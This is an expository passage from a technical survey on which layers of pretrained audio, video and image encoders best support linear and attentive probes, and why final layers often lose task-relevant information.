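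*Composing General Audio Representation by Fusing Multilayer Features of a Pre-trained Model* (2022) had already reached the same conclusion for everyday sound. It used linear probes on nine tasks to test three networks trained on labelled sound clips, two convolutional and one a 12-block transformer. In each network, the best layer depended on the task. BEATs learns by filling in hidden sound instead of from labels, so this dependence isn't limited to one kind of training. Music has received less attention in this line of work. Hurt and Yang's study of singing voices comes closest, but both their encoders learned from speech, and they note that encoders pretrained on music still need to be tested.

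### How much the last layer loses

*Listening at the Right Layer*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares encoders trained by masked prediction, contrastive learning, self-distillation, transcription, noise removal and matching sound with text, as well as encoders designed to represent speakers. In about half of the combinations of encoder and task, the final layer scored at least 10 points lower than a better layer, and the largest gaps were between 24 and 38 points. Choosing the best of a dozen or two layers typically raises a score by about a point through luck alone, which is far too little to explain these gaps.

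The average could still mislead anyone who uses one encoder for one purpose, because in the other half of the combinations the loss was under 10 points, and a score on a small test set can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to depth. The losses were also recoverable with little data. Probes trained on a few labelled examples gained 11 to 13 points over the final layer in encoders of the same length, and a method that picks layers without labels helped in 11 of 12 tests on transcribing languages with few recordings.

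## Video models: actions, motion and physics by layer

In video encoders, a probe can read how fast something moves from the earliest layers, but which way it moves only from about a third of the way up. Speech encoders have a comparable order, with sound easy to read near the input and words easy to read higher up. Above the point where direction becomes readable, the best layer depends on the task. In V-JEPA 2, the middle layers are best for detecting impossible events in one set of test videos, while action recognition keeps improving until just before the last layer.

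### The jump at one third of the depth

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probes every layer of VideoMAE-v2 and of V-JEPA 2 in three sizes (Large, Huge and Giant). In the main task, a linear probe on the average of all tokens classifies videos from IntPhys as physically possible or impossible. IntPhys pairs synthetic videos so that one obeys ordinary physics and in the other an object vanishes, turns from a cube into a cone, or reverses its path. The two differ only at a single "breakpoint" frame, so colour and texture don't help the probe.

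In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent (chance) for the first third of the network, rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent, peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. It comes at roughly layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large and layer 13 of 40 in the Giant version. Relative depth is a better guide to where the jump occurs than it was for phonemes in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, but the three V-JEPA 2 models share a training objective and recipe, which the speech models did not.

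The curve had the same shape for vanishing objects, changing shapes and broken paths. An attentive probe with a small added network showed the same rise at that depth. The largest VideoMAE-v2 also showed a jump at about a third of its depth, but the smaller versions showed no reliable jump at any depth. Joseph and colleagues suggest that capacity, the size of the training set or the pixel-filling objective may be responsible, but their data can't separate these explanations.

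They also tested whether the middle layers help with a more realistic use, detecting impossible videos by prediction error. They trained a new predictor network on each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large and checked whether its error, a measure of surprise, was larger for impossible videos. The middle third of the encoder was best again. A linear probe found almost nothing at layer 0, but the predictor did well there too, probably because it could compute the missing structure itself. A more powerful reader makes results differ less between layers, as it would in the XOR example.

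### Tasks with and without the jump

Joseph and colleagues repeated the sweep on V-JEPA 2 Large with four other tasks to check whether accuracy jumps at a third of the depth on any task, which could happen if the network's features generally become useful there. Accuracy jumped at that depth for only one task, telling shuffled videos from unshuffled ones. It did not jump for classifying ImageNet photographs, counting the objects in synthetic scenes, or recognising the actions in Something-Something-v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects.

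These controls rule out a general effect of depth. They also suggest that "physics" is too strong a name for the zone, because a network that registered only breaks in continuity would produce both curves. An impossible IntPhys video has a break at one frame, and a shuffled video has many. Joseph and colleagues come close to this reading when they link the zone to tasks that depend on coherence over the whole clip.

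### Speed before direction

To see which quantities become readable at the jump, Joseph and colleagues made 392 videos of a single ball rolling without friction, filmed from above, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. They made another 280 in which the ball accelerates. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the jump. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the network does not seem to work out velocity first and derive acceleration from it.

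Earlier layers hold some information about direction, but it is tied to particular places in the frame. A probe on the average of all patches could combine these weak local signals and reach moderate scores in the early layers. A probe on a single patch became reliable only between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, counting from 0. At the same depth, probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. So at the jump, direction becomes readable from almost any patch, where before a probe had to combine patches from across the frame.

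Motion direction and physical plausibility become readable at the same depth, but Joseph and colleagues found that the two sets of probes rely on largely separate directions in vector space. Only 7 to 13 per cent of the plausibility subspace lay within the motion-direction subspace, about what two random subspaces of those sizes would share in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The shared depth therefore may not mean that the network uses one to judge the other.

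The two tasks may share a mechanism. At the jump, some attention heads begin to attend mainly to patches nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked this local attention inside the zone and measured how much performance fell. Each time step in the table covers two frames.

| Attention blocked in the zone | Motion direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
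| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Patches up to 3 away | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Time steps up to 1 away | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Time steps up to 3 away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |

This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it comes from changing the network. Direction survives either kind of block alone but collapses under both together, while image classification hardly changes. The two motion tasks respond differently, however. The combined block that destroys direction leaves plausibility at 61.7 per cent, and the longer block in time that reduces plausibility to chance leaves direction mostly intact. Wider blocks also lower ImageNet accuracy, to 11.2 per cent in the most extreme case, so the damage is specific to motion only when the block is narrow.

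Information about motion direction is also spread across many directions in the vectors. Joseph and colleagues deleted one probe's direction after another, as Elazar and colleagues did for part of speech, and needed 40 to 50 rounds to make motion direction unreadable. Changing the vectors along one probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing them along all the probes' directions brought it within half a degree.

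### Physics tests that favour later layers

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found a different layer profile on two newer benchmarks. IntPhys2 groups its clips in scenes of four, two possible and two impossible, and a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scoring would get about 17 per cent of scenes right. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) consists of pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Punzo and colleagues used the 4,943 pairs that they could turn into a choice between plausible and implausible.

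The 40-block version of V-JEPA 2 was probed at four depths, using a small network with hidden layers on the average of all tokens. On MVP, the score rose from 51.56 per cent at a quarter of the depth to 86.31 per cent at the last layer. On IntPhys2, it rose from chance (16 per cent) at a quarter of the depth to 54.24 per cent at three quarters.

The lower part of these profiles fits the earlier result reasonably well. A jump at one third of the depth falls between the sampled depths of 0.25 and 0.50, so the four samples should show a low score followed by a high one. The results conflict in the later layers, where Joseph and colleagues saw a decline towards the output but V-JEPA 2 does not decline on MVP.

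| | Joseph and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | IntPhys: synthetic pairs that differ at one frame | IntPhys2: synthetic scenes of four clips; MVP: near-identical pairs from three sources |
| Score | Share of videos classified correctly | Share of pairs or scenes without a mistake |
| Probe | Linear; attentive with a small network | Linear; small network; attentive |
| Pooling | Average, except for the attentive probe | Average, except for the attentive probe |
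| Layers | All | Four |

Pooling can't explain the disagreement because both studies pool the same way. The type of probe doesn't explain it either, since V-JEPA 2's last layer was the best of the four depths in five of the six combinations of benchmark and probe, including both with a linear probe. The exception was the small-network probe on IntPhys2. Sampling only four layers could hide a narrow peak at, say, 0.4 of the depth, but performance would have to fall steeply after it and then rise again for the last layer to beat the one at 0.5.

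That leaves the benchmark as the most likely cause. Only 172 of the 4,943 MVP pairs come from IntPhys. More than 2,000 test, for example, whether a ball could have ended up where it did or whether a rotating plank could have taken its path. Judging an outcome may take more processing than noticing that an object has vanished between two frames, which would make the best layer a later one. Nobody has tested this, but an easy way would be to sweep every layer separately for each source of videos. The strict scoring could widen the differences between layers but is unlikely to change their order much.

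The MVP result is more reliable than the IntPhys2 result. The MVP test set has 989 pairs, so a score of 86 per cent has a standard error of about one point, and the rise with depth is much larger than that. The IntPhys2 test set has 51 scenes, so each scene counts for two points. The standard error is about seven points, so the peak at three quarters of the depth could be due to chance.

Controls by Punzo and colleagues show that the probes rely on change over time. Replacing each clip with one repeated frame lowered every score, and shuffling the frames cut the small network's MVP score by 25 to 48 points, depending on the encoder. On IntPhys2, shuffling sometimes had no effect. It left the score of V-JEPA 2.1, the newest of the family, exactly the same with both the linear and the attentive probe, so some of the success on that benchmark must come from cues that don't depend on the order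 of events. Randomly relabelling the training clips cut the attentive probe's MVP score to between 9 and 17 per cent, so its high scores don't come from capacity alone.

The best depth also depends on the model. Across the three generations of V-JEPA, the last of the four sampled depths was best in 10 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and probe. Across VideoMAE and VideoMAE-v2, it was best in only 1 of 12. This could be because V-JEPA predicts vectors while VideoMAE predicts pixels, but the two families also differ in training data.

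Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, cite a study by Musa and colleagues, who probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Musa and colleagues could read camera motion best at 60 to 70 per cent of the depth, but found intuitive physics near chance. So of three tests of physics on overlapping sets of models, one found the best layer in the middle, one found it near the end, and this one found no particular best layer.

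### Action recognition with every layer of seven models

LAYERSCOPE is the widest comparison of video encoder layers for recognising what is happening in a clip. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues averaged the token vectors after each block, and tested the final normalisation and projection separately. For classification, they trained a linear probe on eight labelled clips per class. For clustering, they grouped the clips without labels and measured how well the groups matched the true classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated both ten times with different random seeds.

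The clips come from Breakfast (people preparing food), UCF101 (101 kinds of action) and HMDB51 (51 kinds). The table gives each model's best layer and its gain over the last layer, in points out of 100. A dash means the last layer was best.

| Model (video blocks) | Breakfast | UCF101, classification | UCF101, clustering | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 Large (24) | 22, +2.2 | 23, +0.6 | 23, +0.1 | 23, +0.1 |
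| PE-AV Small (4) | – | 1, +0.9 | 1, +6.9 | 1, +3.0 |
| PE-AV Large (4) | 2, +1.0 | 1, +3.2 | 1, +2.7 | 2, +2.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (42) | 15, +2.1 | 14, +9.4 | 13, +16.8 | 14, +8.2 |
| X-CLIP (12) | – | – | 10, +0.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (28) | – | – | – | – |
| LCO-Embedding-Omni (36) | – | 34, +0.3 | 35, +0.6 | 33, +1.1 |

Of the seven models, only Gemma 4 and the two PE-AV models did much better at an intermediate layer than at the last one. In six of the seven, some intermediate layer beat the last one on at least one task, but Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues picked each best layer from the same scores that measure its gain, so gains of a fraction of a point are no larger than chance would produce. Qwen3-VL-Embedding and LCO-Embedding-Omni, which were trained to output embeddings, do best at or just before the last layer, much like text models trained for that purpose.

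V-JEPA 2 Large appears both here and in the physics sweep by Joseph and colleagues. Both groups averaged its tokens and trained linear probes on every layer. The probes did best in the middle third of the network for impossible events and at layers 22 and 23 of 24 for actions. Because the network, pooling and type of probe were the same, the difference must come mostly from the task. This also agrees with the control experiments, in which action recognition did not show the jump.

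Gemma 4's best layers are at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.36, and clips become harder to classify in the layers above them. The model was trained to write text, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues point out that this training doesn't reward a good average vector for a video. Its default embedding is much worse than any of its better layers. On UCF101 the default embedding classified 18.8 per cent of clips correctly, against 80.2 per cent for layer 14 and 70.8 per cent for the last layer. Judging the model by its default embedding would therefore greatly underestimate how well it can recognise actions.

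The embedding models usually do better with their default output than with their best layer. Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 60.3 per cent on Breakfast with its default output and 46.5 per cent with its best layer. Across all seven models on Breakfast and the two UCF101 tasks, the best layer beat the default in 11 of 21 comparisons.

PE-AV's first video layer is often its best, but the model has only four layers, so its profile is very coarse and its first layer has little in common with the first layer of a 42-block network. The seven models also differ in size, training data and preprocessing, so Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues treat the profiles as descriptive and don't attribute them to the training objectives. They also tried to predict the best layer without labels, using the geometry of the vectors, with mixed results.

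### Matching text to video

Searching for a video with a written query uses one layer for the text and one for the video. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues scored every such pair of layers in the five models that map text and video into one space. Qwen3-VL-Embedding has 28 × 28 = 784 pairs. The score, nDCG@10, measures how near the top of the first ten results the right video appears, and a perfect score is 1.

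Nearly all the best pairs of text and video layers were at or near the end of both stacks. Qwen3-VL-Embedding and PE-AV Large did best with the last text layer and the last video layer on both test sets. LCO-Embedding-Omni also did best with the last layers on one test set, and on the other it gained less than a point from using layers 34 and 35 of 36 instead. Only X-CLIP gained much from an earlier layer. Using the second-to-last video layer instead of the last raised its score from 0.333 to 0.401 on one test set and from 0.395 to 0.415 on the other.

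This preference may come from how the layers were read. For retrieval, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues passed every layer through the model's own final normalisation, pooling and projection, which the model's developers had fitted to the last layer. They trained no new projection for the other layers. A middle layer could hold everything needed to match a clip with a sentence and still score badly, because the projection was fitted to information in a different form.

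Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested PE-AV on the UCF101 clips in both ways. A newly trained linear probe named the action best from the first video layer. When they instead used the model's own projection to match each clip with written descriptions of the actions, the last of the four video layers was best. The clips and actions were the same in both tests, so the method of reading changed which layer was best.

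### Video generators and the noise level

Video generators such as LTX-Video, Wan and Cosmos are diffusion models. To train them, developers compress a video, add random noise to it, and teach a transformer to recover the clean version, at noise levels from slight to overwhelming. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. To use such a model as an encoder, a researcher compresses a real video, adds a chosen amount of noise, runs the transformer once and reads the vectors from one of its blocks. Each reading point is therefore defined by both a block and a noise level.

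*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) tested features from three depths of video generators at four noise levels. In every generator, features from the middle of the network at a low noise level, but not the lowest, carried the most information about the scene's three-dimensional layout. The paper explains that with too little noise the network has hardly anything to remove, and with too much it has hardly any video left to interpret. It suggests that late layers did worse because they specialise in rendering individual frames.

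Punzo and colleagues probed the largest LTX-Video model at four of its 48 blocks and ten noise levels, which makes 40 reading points where V-JEPA 2 had four. The best block was 24, exactly halfway, for all six combinations of benchmark and probe in their main comparison (though one of their control experiments lists block 48 for the attentive probe on IntPhys2). The best noise level was much less stable:

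| Probe | IntPhys2: best noise level, score (%) | MVP: best noise level, score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1, 49.7 | 0.8, 50.2 |
| Small network | 0.2, 45.1 | 0.6, 68.6 |
| Attentive | 0.2, 48.4 | 0.4, 83.0 |

Punzo and colleagues saw no steady change in the scores as the noise decreased. Some of this scatter is what chance would produce, because the highest of 40 scores, each measured on 51 scenes, will fall at an arbitrary noise level if the level makes little difference. The larger MVP test set is more reliable, but the best noise level there still moves from 0.8 to 0.4 as the probe becomes more capable. For this model at least, the best block seems more likely to carry over to a new task than the best noise level. Although LTX-Video offered more reading points to choose from, it matched or slightly beat the encoders only with linear probes. With attentive probes, it had the lowest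 score on both benchmarks.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics: When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show* (2026) is one of several studies that found physical properties easier to decode from a generator's internal vectors than from its inputs or outputs. If so, a generator would contain physical information that doesn't appear in its videos. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that this comparison is unfair. At every denoising step, the model's output implies an estimate of the clean sample, which the model computes from the same vectors being probed. A probe that does better on the vectors than on the output may therefore show only that the information is easier to decode from the vectors.

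Ghorbani tested whether layers add information to a model's intermediate estimate of its output, using two versions of MDM and one of MotionDiffuse, which generate human movement. These models output a moving body instead of pixels, so balance and time in the air can be calculated exactly from each estimate. With the usual baselines, the layers seemed to predict both better than the estimate did. After Ghorbani tuned all the probes in the same way, adding a layer to the estimate raised the score for either by at most 0.01, and a control with a known effect showed that the method could detect a gain of that size. The exception was early in denoising, when MDM's layers added about 0.08 in R², a gain that faded as the sample became cleaner. In MotionDiffuse, the early gain was small and unreliable.

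Ghorbani also tested Wan 2.1, which does generate video. Linear probes could not tell whether a clip was physically plausible from its compressed form, before any block had processed it, but they could after one fixed non-linear transformation of that form. As in the first layer of the XOR example, the information was present but a linear probe could not read it. Part of the rise in probe performance from a generator's input to its middle blocks may therefore reflect how poorly a linear probe reads the compressed input.

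### Force

In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested whether 13 pretrained models represent differences in force, such as when a fridge door and a cabinet door swing along the same path but one takes much more effort to open. They used two sets of videos with synchronised force measurements: Hoi!, in which people open drawers and doors with an instrumented gripper, and RH20T, in which people steer robot arms through more than 140 tasks. Their probe gives each token one linear score and takes the highest score at each time step as the predicted force. They used validation scenes to choose which layer to probe.

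Probes on most models could tell when contact occurred but not how hard the push or pull was. In the gripper's camera view, two encoders that don't process motion, DINOv3 and VGGT-Ω, detected contact with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92, similar to the 0.89 of the video model V-JEPA 2.1. Within a contact, the best correlation between predicted and measured force was 0.53 on Hoi! and 0.20 on RH20T, both from V-JEPA 2.1, and no model explained more than 17 per cent of the variance in force.

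The correlation with force rose with depth in V-JEPA and VideoMAE-v2 but was nearly flat across the blocks of the generators, including Wan and Cosmos. The 14-billion-weight version of Wan did about as well on Hoi! as the 1.3-billion-weight version. Tristram and colleagues conclude that neither size nor depth helps the generators on that dataset.

The flat profile may come from how the generators were tested rather than from missing information. Tristram and colleagues ran every generator at zero noise and read the larger ones at only five depths. A sweep over blocks at a single noise level can miss a peak that appears at another, and *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* found that the lowest noise level was not the best one for reading a scene's layout. The large Wan model came closer to V-JEPA 2.1 on RH20T, which has about ten times as many training examples, with a correlation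 of 0.18 against 0.20.

### Spatial state

Yin and colleagues probed ten frozen models for what they call the observer's spatial state, which is knowledge of the surroundings, including what is out of sight. They used videos filmed while moving through indoor scenes. The probes estimated depth and the camera's position, separated individual objects, matched points between views, and gave the direction to an object that had left the frame. Two further tasks were to predict the features of a future view after a given movement, either in one step or by adding up several movements.

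Yin and colleagues swept the layers of four models. The two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, each have 24 blocks, apparently numbered from 0, so block 23 is the last and block 17 is three quarters of the way through.

| Model | Best block by task |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 Large | 23 for separating objects and both prediction tasks; 17 for objects out of view |
| VideoMAE Large | 23 for separating objects and for objects out of view; 17 for both prediction tasks |
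| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 15 for five of six tasks |
| CogVideoX 5B | 10 or earlier for geometry, objects out of view and both prediction tasks |

On the tasks about the visible scene, the encoders tended to improve with depth, while the two generators peaked at intermediate blocks and declined towards the output. The generators' pattern matches the stronger results from LTX-Video's middle layers. The results also limit how far the Physics Emergence Zone generalises. Adding up a series of movements depends on their order as much as detecting a shuffled video does, but V-JEPA 2 adds them up best in its last block, not the middle third.

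Which encoder looked better depended on the layer. At the last block, averaged over clips of different lengths, the error in pointing to hidden objects was 36.5 degrees for VideoMAE and 45.3 for V-JEPA 2. At block 17, with the shortest clips, V-JEPA 2's error was 28.8 degrees, slightly below VideoMAE's lowest error in any setting, 29.4. Error also varied with clip length. VideoMAE's last-block error rose from 29.6 degrees with 8 frames to 54.8 with 24, but longer clips also end at a different camera position, so the task is not the same at both lengths.

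A good score on hidden objects doesn't necessarily mean that a layer stores what the camera saw earlier. Yin and colleagues compared probes that received the whole clip with probes that received only the current frame. Both also received the description of the target object. The earlier frames reduced the error by 10.3 degrees for V-JEPA 2 and 10.0 degrees for Wan. VideoMAE had the lowest error of the three in the main comparison, but the earlier frames reduced its error by only 2.1 degrees, which is indistinguishable from zero.

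## Why the last layers can lose useful information

Probes often perform better on an earlier layer of a text, audio or video encoder than on the last one. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The last blocks may specialise in the pretraining objective, compress the vectors into fewer directions, or generalise worse than earlier blocks to data unlike the pretraining data. More than one explanation can be true of the same network, and some experiments cited as evidence for one support another equally well. Much of the best evidence comes from image encoders, which take less compute to retrain than video models and work in much the same way.

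### Specialisation to the objective

The pretraining loss is computed from the model's output, so the last blocks have to produce what the loss requires, such as a score for every possible next token or the pixels of a hidden patch. This leaves less room in their vectors for other information, as Liu and colleagues suggested for text.

If this explanation is right, the last layers should lose the least information for tasks that resemble the training objective. Adding a separate module after the encoder to do the final conversion should move the best layer closer to the end. Changing what the last layer has to produce should also change what a probe can read from it. Some earlier results already fit these predictions. For example, the last layers of pretrained wav2vec 2.0 become more similar to the input again, but this disappears after fine-tuning for transcription.

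*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test, on a family of Meta encoders for images and video. The largest has 50 blocks and was trained contrastively to match pictures, and later video clips, with captions. The paper tests it layer by layer, alongside encoders trained with other objectives. One task was tracking, which means following an object through a video by comparing patch vectors from frame to frame. This test involves no training, so a probe cannot make up for a poor layer.

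| Encoder | Pretraining objective | Best layer for tracking | Score there | Last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 3B | predicting the next image patch and next word | 13 of 24 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| SigLIP 2 So | contrastive, captioning and spatial losses | 15 of 27 | 51.4 | 45.3 |
| Perception Encoder G | contrastive | 32 of 50 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| DINOv2 g | self-distillation | 40 of 40 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

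DINOv2's training favours features that match corresponding patches, which tracking requires, and its last layer is its best for tracking. On questions about a picture's content, its scores peak in the middle layers and then drop. AIMv2 does well on these questions but loses almost half its tracking score by the last layer. Whether the last layers lose useful information therefore depends on how the training objective matches the task, as the specialisation account predicts. SigLIP 2 is a partial exception, because its last layer tracks worse than its fifteenth even though its training includes a spatial loss.

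These encoders also differ in size and data, so the table alone can't show that the objective is responsible. Bolya and colleagues have better evidence from a series of 24-block encoders. They started from a standard CLIP recipe, made eight changes one after another, and tested the even-numbered layers of each version on object detection. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points over the whole series, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first change. Two of the changes, a larger batch and a different optimiser, help the network fit the contrastive loss, but neither improved the features for detection.

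Another change was attention pooling, which adds a transformer block after the encoder to build the single vector for the whole picture. It moved the best layer deeper and changed the shape of the profile, while most of the other changes only raised or lowered it. This is what we would expect from specialisation if the extra block does part of the conversion. In the final version, the best layer was still about six blocks from the top. Bolya and colleagues call these last blocks a decoder, since they turn general features into the vector that the loss needs. Each version was trained only once and kept all the earlier changes, so the effect of any one change is only roughly known.

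In the 50-block model, the conversion begins at layer 33. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to nearby patches. From layer 33, every patch attends to a few background patches, which store information about the whole picture. Tracking peaks at layer 32, just before this change. Segmentation and depth estimation peak later, at layers 44 and 39, so gathering information about the whole picture seems to help these tasks at first. The loss near the output is gradual and starts at a different layer for each task.

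### Effective rank and the compression valley

The compression account says that later blocks squeeze the vectors into fewer directions and flatten out differences that another task would need. Testing it requires a measure of how many directions a layer uses. Skean and colleagues use matrix-based entropy. Put N vectors from one layer in the rows of a table Z, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which say how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each principal direction. With pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ, the entropy of order α is

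S_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ pᵢ^α,

which becomes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ as α approaches 1, the case they mostly use. A low value means that a few directions dominate.

Effective rank turns an entropy of this sort into a number of directions. A widely used version is RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues proposed in 2023 for judging encoders without labels:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ,

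where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of Z, the square roots of the eigenvalues above. If Z has four equal singular values, each pᵢ is 0.25, the entropy is log 4, and RankMe is 4. If the values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and RankMe is about 1.18. Both tables have an ordinary rank of 4, but the second has little more than one direction in practical use.

The choice between σ and λ matters when comparing papers. For singular values of 97, 1, 1 and 1, matrix-based entropy uses their squares, and exp(S₁) is only 1.003. RankMe is always at least exp(S₁). Skean and colleagues prove the opposite inequality, that effective rank is at most exp(S₁). Their inequality holds for some other definitions of effective rank, such as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, but not for RankMe.

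Skean and colleagues calculated the entropy of the token vectors within a single text at each layer. This entropy dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, which researchers call the compression valley, but hardly changes in BERT. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, the valley is deeper in larger models. It also deepens during training, while the first layers settle early, and it is deeper for texts with many repeated tokens.

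The valley can't explain why the last layers do worse, because Pythia's tokens are most compressed around mid-depth, where its best features come from. Skean and colleagues treat this compression as useful and suggest that the middle layers filter out noise. They also measure compression among the tokens of one text, whereas a probe compares the pooled vectors of many texts. The tokens within a text can therefore become alike while the texts stay far apart.

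Skean and colleagues propose two causes for the entropy valley. The first is the addition of updates to the residual stream, because entropy falls mainly at that step inside each block and much less in the updates themselves. The second is next-token training, because AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch, has a valley and four image encoders with other objectives don't. But next-token training is not enough by itself, since Mamba also predicts the next token and its curves are much flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues leave the underlying cause to future work. The outlier directions that dominate the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B are another possible cause, because a single very large direction lowers the entropy, as the value of 97 does in the example.

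That example also shows that low effective rank need not mean lost information. The three small directions remain, and a linear probe can use them even though they would barely affect cosine similarity. If compression is what hurts the last layers, it should hurt similarity tests more than trained classifiers. This is consistent with the smaller gains from using earlier layers on text classification.

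The direct evidence linking entropy to task scores is a correlation across the layers of one model, Pythia 410M. Neighbouring layers differ by one block, so both quantities change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves over the same layers will often correlate whatever causes them. The statistic, distance correlation, also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether higher entropy goes with better or worse scores. Entropy is not a simple measure of how good a layer is. When Skean and colleagues compared two versions of LLM2Vec with the original Llama 3, the version trained without labelled data had higher entropy within texts, and the one with an extra supervised stage had lower entropy.

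### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

Odonnat and colleagues review two other findings about compression at the end of a network. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer vectors gather around one point per class late in training. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs would map every cat to nearly the same vector, so a probe could recover little about breed. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class points span at most one fewer dimension than there are classes, so effective rank also falls. Rangamani and colleagues found a weaker form of neural collapse in intermediate layers.

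In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues described the tunnel effect, in which a network's early layers make the classes linearly separable and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, mostly compress the result. Accuracy on the training task stays level through the tunnel, while accuracy on unfamiliar data falls. Accuracy on the training task also stayed level in the later layers of the very deep image network that Kornblith and colleagues trained.

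Both accounts come mostly from networks trained on a single classification task, and they apply only loosely to large encoders. An image transformer trained on 21,000 classes with vectors of 768 numbers has far more classes than directions, so its number of classes can't limit how many directions it uses. A language model likewise has far more possible next tokens than directions. Differences within a class could still shrink in such a network, but showing this would require measuring the spread within classes at each layer, which probe scores don't measure. In a classifier, neural collapse is also hard to distinguish from specialisation, because the loss rewards gathering each class at a point.

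### Distribution shift

Skean and colleagues tested image encoders on ImageNet and found that accuracy rose steadily to the last layer in every model except AIM, so they attributed the decline in the last layers to next-token training. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, object that the encoders whose accuracy rose had ImageNet in their pretraining data, so the test can't show how their last layers handle unfamiliar images.

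One study probed every layer of ViT-B on several datasets. ViT-B is an image transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained here on ImageNet-21k. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, accuracy stayed high in the last layers. On CIFAR-10 images degraded with speckle noise, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset and probed its layers again. This time accuracy rose all the way to the last layer on every dataset. They concluded that distribution shift between the pretraining data and the new data is the "primary cause" of the decline.

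The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because fine-tuning made the pictures familiar but also trained the network to predict the same labels as the probe. Probe accuracy rose towards the output in Alain and Bengio's image networks, which were also trained on the probe's labels. Specialisation and distribution shift would therefore both explain the change. The ranking of the datasets by shift is also rough. Odonnat and colleagues estimated the size of the shift from accuracy after fine-tuning, which ranges from 99.15 per cent on Flowers102 to 89.58 per cent on speckle noise. That accuracy also depends on how hard the pictures are to recognise and how many there are to train on. Noise makes pictures harder for any network to recognise, and the speckle set had 8,000 training pictures against 50,000 for clean CIFAR-10.

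One result suggests that the last blocks themselves handle shift poorly. Odonnat and colleagues also probed inside each block, just after the feed-forward network's non-linear step. In the intermediate layers, probes at this point were the most accurate under strong shift, but in the last layers their accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy in the residual stream fell less. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that this is because the stream still carries the output of earlier blocks. If so, the last blocks add little useful information but don't erase everything from earlier blocks.

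Odonnat and colleagues tested the idea on 15 image encoders in their larger study, which also covers the nine language models. In their most controlled experiment, they trained a probe on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on copies with five types of corruption at three levels of severity, keeping the labels and underlying pictures the same. As the corruption grew, the best point for the probe to read from moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the last layer increased. By controlling the corruption, the experimenters intervened on the data, but they created a shift between the probe's training and test pictures, which is not the same as a shift between pretraining and the new task. The experiment shows that features from earlier layers withstand corruption better, which may or may not be why they suit a new dataset better.

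The rest of the evidence is correlational. Across 18 datasets, the gain from the best combination of layer and reading point had a rank correlation of 0.87 with dataset difficulty, measured by the average error of last-layer probes. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a probe that is already right 99 per cent of the time can gain only one percentage point. In DINOv2 Large, the gain doesn't increase with difficulty when measured as a share of the remaining error. The best combination removed on average about 17 per cent of that error on the nine easiest datasets and 12 per cent on the nine hardest.

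Odonnat and colleagues also found smaller gains in models with more pretraining. They count pretraining in tokens processed.

| Family | Pretraining objective | Images processed (billions) | Tokens processed (trillions) | Error removed by the best reading point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | labelled photographs | 1.3 | 0.25 | 15.7 |
| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 1.9 | 1.75 | 12.1 |
| AIMv2 | next image patch and next word | 12.3 | 3.15 | 10.8 |
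| DINOv3 | self-distillation | 4.1 | 3.90 | 7.6 |

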